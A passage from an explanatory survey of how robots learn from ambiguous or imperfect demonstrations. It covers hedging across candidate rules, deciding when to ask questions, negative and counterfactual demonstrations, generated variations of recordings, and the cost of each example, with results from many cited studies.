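Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, apply this idea to setting a table with eight items, three of which have to be stacked in a particular order. A learner that has seen people put dishes down before cutlery cannot tell whether that order was a coincidence or a convention. From 30 demonstrations, their system derived 25 candidate rules and a probability for each, with the true rule only the fourth most likely.

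The planner can weigh all the rules at once by adding the probability of each rule that a plan satisfies and subtracting the probability of each rule that it breaks. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the robot only has to put out a bowl, and a 30% chance that it has to put out a plate first and then the bowl. Putting out the bowl alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Putting out the plate and then the bowl satisfies both rules and scores 1, so the robot does that, even though only the less likely rule requires the plate.

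Shah and colleagues compared this approach with following only the most likely rule or only the few most likely rules. The table shows results from 20,000 simulated runs for each version.

| Rules considered | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest one | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| The likeliest three | 13 | 4,882 |
| The likeliest four | 5 | 4,253 |
| All 25 | 3 | 1,962 |

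The most likely rule lacked one of the ordering requirements, so a robot that followed it failed about half the time. Adding two more rules almost eliminated the failures, although neither was the true rule. On a real robot arm, the version that followed the most likely rule broke the true one in 8 of 20 runs, and the other versions never did.

The robot's caution made it safer but less flexible. The version that considered all 25 rules used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders for placing the items. This hardly matters for a dinner table, but it might if an item were often missing or another person were working at the same table.

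Hedging does not work when the candidate rules conflict. If Cowling's robot arm faced one red ball and two green ones, no single ball would satisfy both "take the green ball" and "take the odd one out". The planner would follow the more probable rule, so a question would help more than it would with the laptop. Hedging also requires candidate rules that cover what the person wants. In MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, the lead researcher, Ankit Shah, describes plans to let people correct the robot in words, for instance by telling it to place the knife before the fork.

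### Adding instructions to a demonstration

*A Formal Framework for Combining Natural Instruction and Demonstration for End-User Programming* (Fritz and Gil, 2011) combines a demonstration with written instructions to teach a computer a strategy game. In its example, a player who faces two enemy soldiers builds four of their own before attacking. The demonstration fits both "build four soldiers" and "build twice as many soldiers as the enemy has". The player's written instructions mention twice the number of opponents, which shows that the second rule is the intended one.

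The instructions have gaps too. The phrase "attack him, wait until he is dead" does not specify who should attack. If it follows an instruction to repeat something for every enemy, it is also unclear whether the waiting should be repeated. Fritz and Gil translate such text into a program with the alternatives left open, then compare it step by step with one demonstration. The computer discards any version that would have acted differently from the player in the demonstration. If the player attacks one enemy, waits, and then attacks the next, the program must repeat the waiting for each enemy.

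The test used 18 sets of instructions for the same strategy, made by progressively removing detail from a perfect description. One demonstration was enough to recover the intended program, or an equivalent one, in every case. The vaguest instructions fitted about 6.5 trillion programs, and in some cases the computer found a suitable one after only 7,593 search steps.

The demonstration helped fill in particulars, such as which soldier should attack. It helped much less with the structure of the program, and the search became disproportionately harder when the instructions did not indicate where a repetition ended. Words and demonstrations therefore complement each other, because a sentence can easily state a general rule that a single example cannot.

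Fritz and Gil wrote all the instructions themselves in a restricted form of English and did not test how natural users would find it. A related system, described in *TellMe learning procedures from tutorial instruction* (Gil, Ratnakar and Fritz, 2011), can also ask follow-up questions when instructions are incomplete. The paper reports preliminary studies in which non-programmers easily taught the system procedures with many steps.

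### Ambiguous instructions

An instruction can be ambiguous even when the demonstrations were not. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups in either of two bins, and a user asks it to "move the cup to a bin". The robot only needs to know which bin the user wants this time, and the answer "the left one" settles that. After an ambiguous demonstration, the robot has to find out a rule, so an answer such as "colour does not matter" affects how it does the task from then on. Results on when to ask about instructions therefore may not carry over to demonstrations, but they do help show how much of a burden questions are.

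In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) give a robot three ways to respond to an instruction. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model judges which outcomes fit the instruction. If only one option fits, the robot carries it out. If several fit, it asks the user to choose. If none fits, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

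These models are often overconfident, so the robot cannot rely on their stated probabilities. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 example situations in which they knew the right options, and used them to set a threshold that should keep all the right options under consideration in at least 85% of new cases. A low threshold makes the robot safer but also makes it ask more. When they prompted the model to reason step by step before judging, it classed almost every case as ambiguous and in some tests asked nearly every time. It balanced safety against the number of questions better when they had it first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning was.

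When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened in about 6% of its steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. On a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the first two figures were almost equal, at 5% and 6%. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step, which probably understates how much the questions interrupt the user.

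The choice of question also matters. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system for handling requests such as "bring me a book" when several books are in view. The system asks about the property whose answer should narrow the options most. Suppose there are four books of the same size, two of them red, one white and one black. Asking about size wouldn't narrow the options, while asking about colour would identify the book half the time and leave two candidates otherwise. If two properties are equally informative, the system chooses the one that people remember more easily, based on a survey with 1,200 responses. Text and colour generally ranked above material and size.

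Online participants answered one question per scene, and the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time. When a vision-language model wrote the question freely, the figure was 79.4%. Participants also found the system's questions easier to answer. The experiment used photographs rather than a robot, and included only scenes in which one good question could identify the object.

A household robot may have to decide whether to ask when it has received no complete instruction at all. In He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a language-model-based assistant sees a simulated person begin an activity and has to work out how to help, over several days. The researchers score it with

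utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

An assistant that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asks a question at every second step, it has to be right 90% of the time to score the same. Asking at every step would raise the score only if it more than doubled the accuracy.

He and colleagues found that assistants that asked questions generally did better than those that only guessed, but asking more questions did not reliably improve the score. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to ask was accurate with relatively few questions. One that relied on a few examples in its prompt was also accurate, but asked the most questions.

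The utility formula penalizes every question equally, but Cakmak and Thomaz's teachers needed about three seconds to answer a label query and 24 to answer a demonstration query. The simulated people also always answered the assistant, so the results cannot show how soon a real household would start ignoring it.

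## Trials of counterfactual and negative demonstrations

After the teacher in the green-ball room has gripped a ball of each colour, 8 hypotheses remain, and they differ only in which cubes they include. If the teacher then makes clear that the robot should leave the red cube alone, that rules out the 4 hypotheses that include it. Excluding the green cube in the same way leaves 2 hypotheses, and excluding the blue cube leaves only "any ball", which is what the teacher wanted.

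The robot has to know that each refusal was deliberate. In the original demonstration, the teacher also left the cubes and the other balls alone. If the robot treated every untouched object as refused, it would conclude that the teacher wanted only green balls. The teacher can avoid this by saying "no" when the robot reaches for a cube. Bensch and Hellström plan to add such feedback to their learning method.

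A robot that considers every possible set of objects needs one example for each kind of object, or 144 in the larger version of the room. Refusals are much more informative when the hypotheses are restricted. If each property must either have one fixed value or not matter, the teacher can rule out everything except "any ball" with three examples, by gripping two balls that differ in everything but shape and then refusing one cube.

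The teacher's choice of which cube to refuse also matters. After a single grip of a green ball, the four readings from the opening example remain. Refusing a green cube rules out "any green object" and "any object", because the cube differs from the ball only in shape. Refusing a blue cube rules out only "any object", because the cube differs in both shape and colour and the robot cannot tell which difference led to the refusal.

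### Learning from failed attempts

A failed attempt at a longer task has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. A successful five-step attempt shows that the steps together were good enough. If the attempt fails and any of the steps could have been at fault, there are 31 possible combinations of faulty steps.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses successful demonstrations to help identify what went wrong in failed ones. Its method looks for a reward function whose best behaviour accumulates each feature in amounts similar to the successful demonstrations and different from the failed ones. Suppose someone carries a cup slowly when they succeed and quickly when they spill it, but holds it equally upright both times. The method can then attribute the failure to speed. If the failed attempts were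 also closer to the table's edge, these examples would not be enough to determine whether speed or position was at fault. In tests on simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only the successes, especially when there were few successes.

In *Donut as I Do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) consider a robot that has seen only failures. The robot stays close to the failed attempts where they agree. Where they vary, it tries actions near the demonstrators' average but not at it. The "donut" is the resulting range of actions, with a hole at the average. This method assumes that people who fail are roughly right, and that they are most reliable where they are most consistent. The robot would therefore copy a mistake that every demonstrator makes. It also needs a way to tell whether its own attempts succeed.

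Negative examples need not be failures. *JEDI* (2026) describes a robot learner that receives a few demonstrations of a new task and imitates them without further training. Such a learner can often predict the next step from the camera image alone and ignore the demonstrations. To prevent this, the training swaps in demonstrations of a different task in the same scene, or of the same task done in a different way, and adds the penalty

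max(0, m + error with the right demonstrations − error with the wrong ones).

With m = 0.1 and errors of 0.30 and 0.32, the penalty is 0.08. It falls to zero only when the wrong demonstrations raise the prediction error by at least 0.1, which requires the learner to use their content. The credit problem is smaller here because the task or method shown in each demonstration is already known from the training data.

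### Demonstrating again after a change

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three things. In a counterfactual demonstration, someone changes a feature of the scene and shows the right behaviour again. In a counterfactual explanation, a system shows a person an altered scene and asks whether the change matters. A counterfactual action is one that the demonstrator did not take but may have meant to take.

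Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested new demonstrations under changed conditions on a real robot arm. Their policy had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and the same pink table surface. It succeeded about 65% of the time in those conditions. They considered twelve changes, such as coloured light, a laptop on the table or a person standing nearby. The person made little difference, but a small change in the table's height cut success to about 10%.

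To predict which changes would hurt the policy's performance, the researchers had an image-editing model apply each change to 100 recorded images, then measured how unusual the edited images were in the policy's internal representation. For the two policies they tested, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points.

They collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they predicted one policy would perform worst: blue light, a blue table surface and a different table height. Training the policy further on these demonstrations raised its success rate two- to sevenfold in those conditions. Its success rate also rose two- to fivefold with other colours of light and background, which the new demonstrations did not include.

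The new demonstrations under blue light showed the robot that the colour of the light does not matter, because the original movement is still right. Those at a different table height also taught it a skill, because the robot has to move differently. The trial had no comparison policy trained on 300 extra demonstrations under ordinary conditions, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the changes well. A motion-planning program had produced the original demonstrations, so the trial also provides little evidence about how well people would teach after such changes.

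### Asking people which changes matter

Suppose a household robot has learned to fetch ceramic mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner sees the crash but may not realise that the material caused it. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, propose the following procedure:

1. The user watches the robot fail and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
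2. A computer searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the user did, such as replacing glass with ceramic.
3. The user sees the robot succeed in the altered scene and says whether the changed feature should matter.
4. If it should not, the computer copies the user's demonstration with every other value of that feature and trains the robot on the copies.

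The third step is necessary because the search identifies only what affects the robot, not what the user wants. The user may consider the glass object a cup rather than a mug, and then the material matters.

Peng and colleagues tested the procedure with 20 people and three simulated tasks: moving to a goal, unlocking a door on the way to a goal, and putting one object on another with a robot arm. They collected 240 responses. People identified the cause of a failure significantly more accurately when they saw the altered scene than when they saw only the failure. The improvement was largest in the robot-arm task, which had 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. In a pilot study of that task, none of the five people did better than chance without help.

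In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, people judged the failure first and then judged it again with the altered scene, so part of the improvement may come from judging the same failure twice. The experimenters also told participants what the robot was supposed to do, so the study tested whether people could apply a stated goal, not whether the robot could infer a person's own goal.

When the changed feature did matter, as in "go to the blue object", participants said so 79% of the time. If a participant wrongly said it didn't matter, the computer would produce dozens of demonstrations that teach the robot to ignore something its user cares about.

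More accurate answers also led to more efficient training. Peng and colleagues measured this in simulations that varied the correct feature as often as participants had identified it, and a random feature the rest of the time. The results therefore show how useful answers of that accuracy would be, but no participant taught a robot from beginning to end.

### Working out what an imperfect demonstrator meant

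The method in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* assumes that the demonstrator is trying to convey a fairly simple policy, and that their errors make the policy look more complicated than it is. For each recorded action, the method includes every action within a distance Δ of it. Training penalises the policy for being uncertain and for choosing actions outside this range, but not for differing from the recorded action within it. The method needs no new scenes or answers.

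Suppose someone steers a robot towards a slowly moving puck with joystick values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Ordinary behavioural cloning may learn the wobble. With Δ = 0.2, a constant value of 0.7 is acceptable at every step, and a network that tends to give similar outputs in similar situations will probably output values close to that.

In the main trial, 20 people used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes each, sometimes missing the puck. The researchers trained policies on samples of this play in five sizes, from 10 to 160 seconds, repeating the training ten times for each size. On average, the new method hit the puck significantly more often than ordinary cloning and two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations. It also took less time per hit.

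The same people provided demonstrations for three simulated tasks. The new method scored 10% higher than ordinary cloning at crossing an intersection and 39% higher at balancing a pole. In a car-racing game it drove about 25 times as far, partly because ordinary cloning did so badly.

Designers must choose Δ themselves. If it is too large, the policy becomes simpler than the demonstrator intended and can perform worse than ordinary cloning. The method also tends to learn a single strategy when demonstrators used several, and a single task when they had different goals.

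It would not help the green-ball robot, because the teacher made no mistake. It also would not correct the person who pressed with 9 newtons instead of 10. A steady 9 newtons is already a simple policy that fits the recording, so nothing would lead the computer to choose 10.

### Generating altered recordings

Image and video models can now produce variations of a demonstration without anyone repeating it. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several such methods. GenAug and ROSIE, both from 2023, change the scene's appearance. MimicGen, also from 2023, builds new demonstrations by adapting and recombining parts of old ones. SIDO, a more recent method, moves an object and changes the robot's action to match.

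An altered recording contains no new information about what the demonstrator wanted, so someone has to decide which changes leave the right action the same. Recolouring a green ball while keeping the grip teaches the robot that colour does not matter, which is right if the teacher wants any ball but wrong if the teacher wants only green ones. Turning the ball into a cube while keeping the grip teaches the robot to grip anything.

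*Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) addresses cases where the action should change. It uses a video model to replace the object a person is handling while keeping the background, lighting and camera position. The model can also change how the person moves, since a large box and a small one call for different grips. The method then converts the results into training data for humanoid robots. The new movements come from what the model has learned about how people usually handle things, not from the original demonstrator.

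Alternatively, the scene can stay the same while the instruction changes, which is useful for robots that ignore instructions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with recordings of a robot moving around. At points where the robot could have gone another way, a vision-language model proposes a different instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command that would carry it out, such as "turn right". A small policy trained to follow such commands then generates the movement, which CAST adds to the data as an alternative ending.

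Glossop and colleagues explain the benefit with I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much information the instruction ℓ provides about the action a beyond what the image o provides. If the robot always turns right in a particular corridor, this is zero for images of that corridor, and the policy can predict the action without the instruction. If half of the examples instead pair an instruction to turn left with a left turn, the instruction provides one bit of information, and the policy has to use it to predict the action.

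The resulting navigation policy was tested on 27 instructions in three real environments. It outperformed the same kind of model, trained without the alternative endings, by 27%. The paper also describes this as doubling the success rate, so the 27% is presumably in percentage points. A robot arm that had to pick up objects among distractors improved by a similar amount.

### Choosing what to vary

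The main objection to all these methods is that someone must already suspect which feature to vary. A factory engineer who has never noticed that workers lift parts over the spot where a clamp used to be will not think to ask for a demonstration without the lift. The pilot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that people also guess badly. A guess can also be too narrow. In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that a policy retrained on only one kind of visual change, such as lighting or extra objects, always had at least one other condition in which it failed every time.

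One answer is to vary many things at random. D'urso and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks: passing a cube between robot arms and stacking one cube on another. They trained policies on ordinary demonstrations and tested them under 22 visual changes that should not affect the task. Success fell from 96% to 30% for passing and from 90% to 32% for stacking.

The next experiment compared random variation with a more selective method. This method shows the policy an original image and an altered version, then measures how far its chosen action shifts. Since the right action is the same for both, a large shift indicates that the policy is wrongly responding to the alteration. The method selects examples with large shifts of different kinds, so that retraining does not keep correcting the same weakness. The table shows average success under the 22 changes after retraining on 20 examples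 for passing the cube and 30 for stacking.

| Altered examples used for retraining | Passing a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Chosen at random | 56% | 60% |
| Largest shifts in action | 74% | 63% |
| Large shifts of different kinds | 96% | 76% |
| A much larger random set | 100% | 89% |

Random variation works if there are enough examples. On the cube-passing task, it needed roughly 100 to 500 to match the selective method. Large random sets also did best under new colours, shadows and objects that had not been among the candidates. The results are averages over only three training runs per method, and D'urso and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

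The number of possible combinations limits random variation. In Peng and colleagues' robot-arm task, one object can have 2,349 combinations of shape and colour (29 × 81), and two objects can have about 5.5 million. Both random variation and the selective method can help identify which irrelevant features confuse a robot, but a person must first decide which features are irrelevant by listing the possible changes and confirming that they leave the right action the same.

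A language model can help a robot decide what to ask about. In a simulated test in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot had eight features to consider while carrying a cup, four of which did not matter, such as its distance from a fork. GPT-5.2 first judged whether each feature mattered, and the robot then chose its questions. With this filter, the robot learned at least as well as when it asked about features at random. But the model could only remove features from a fixed list. The researchers also asked it what a typical person would consider necessary, so it could wrongly discard a feature that matters only to an unusual user.

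CAST gives a language model more freedom by letting it propose the alternatives itself. The improvement in following instructions is evidence that many of its proposals were useful. But the proposals were all alternative things to do in a scene, and the trial did not test whether the model could spot an incidental habit in the original demonstrations.

Another option is to train several policies and look for situations in which they disagree. De Haan and colleagues used disagreement to choose which questions their learner asked the expert, with mixed results. D'urso and colleagues mention combining it with their own method in future. However, policies trained on the same demonstrations may all have learned the same wrong rule. If every policy has learned to grip green objects, they will all reach for the green cube, and the computer will detect no disagreement.

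Peng and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until the robot fails and then searching for the cause. The search still covers only a known list of features, and the method requires a failure first, which is acceptable if a robot might drop a mug but not if a car might crash.

### The cost of each example

A counterfactual demonstration takes the demonstrator about as long as an ordinary one. In the study of people guiding a robot arm with a mug, demonstrations averaged 16.6 seconds after the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about and 17.3 seconds after a general request, not a significant difference. The extra work is in preparing the scene. Changing the colour of a lamp takes moments, but raising a workbench may mean stopping a production line. Majumdar and colleagues needed about an hour to collect 100 demonstrations under each new condition, or about 36 seconds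 each.

In Cakmak and Thomaz's study, teachers judged an action in a fraction of the time they needed to demonstrate one. But the robot has to attempt an action before a teacher can reject it, and some mistakes are too dangerous or expensive to allow.

Generating examples takes computing time. *Augmentron* (2026) describes a system that changes the surroundings in a recording but keeps the robot and the objects it handles. It processes recordings from four cameras in 0.93 times their running time, or about 56 seconds for a one-minute demonstration. An earlier tool takes 16.28 times the running time, or more than 16 minutes for the same demonstration. D'urso and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one graphics card to measure how their policy reacted to tens of thousands of altered images.

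In Peng and colleagues' procedure, one demonstration and one correct answer about colour can produce 81 training examples. Recording these by hand at 17 seconds each would take about 23 minutes, plus the time to find and place 81 differently coloured objects.
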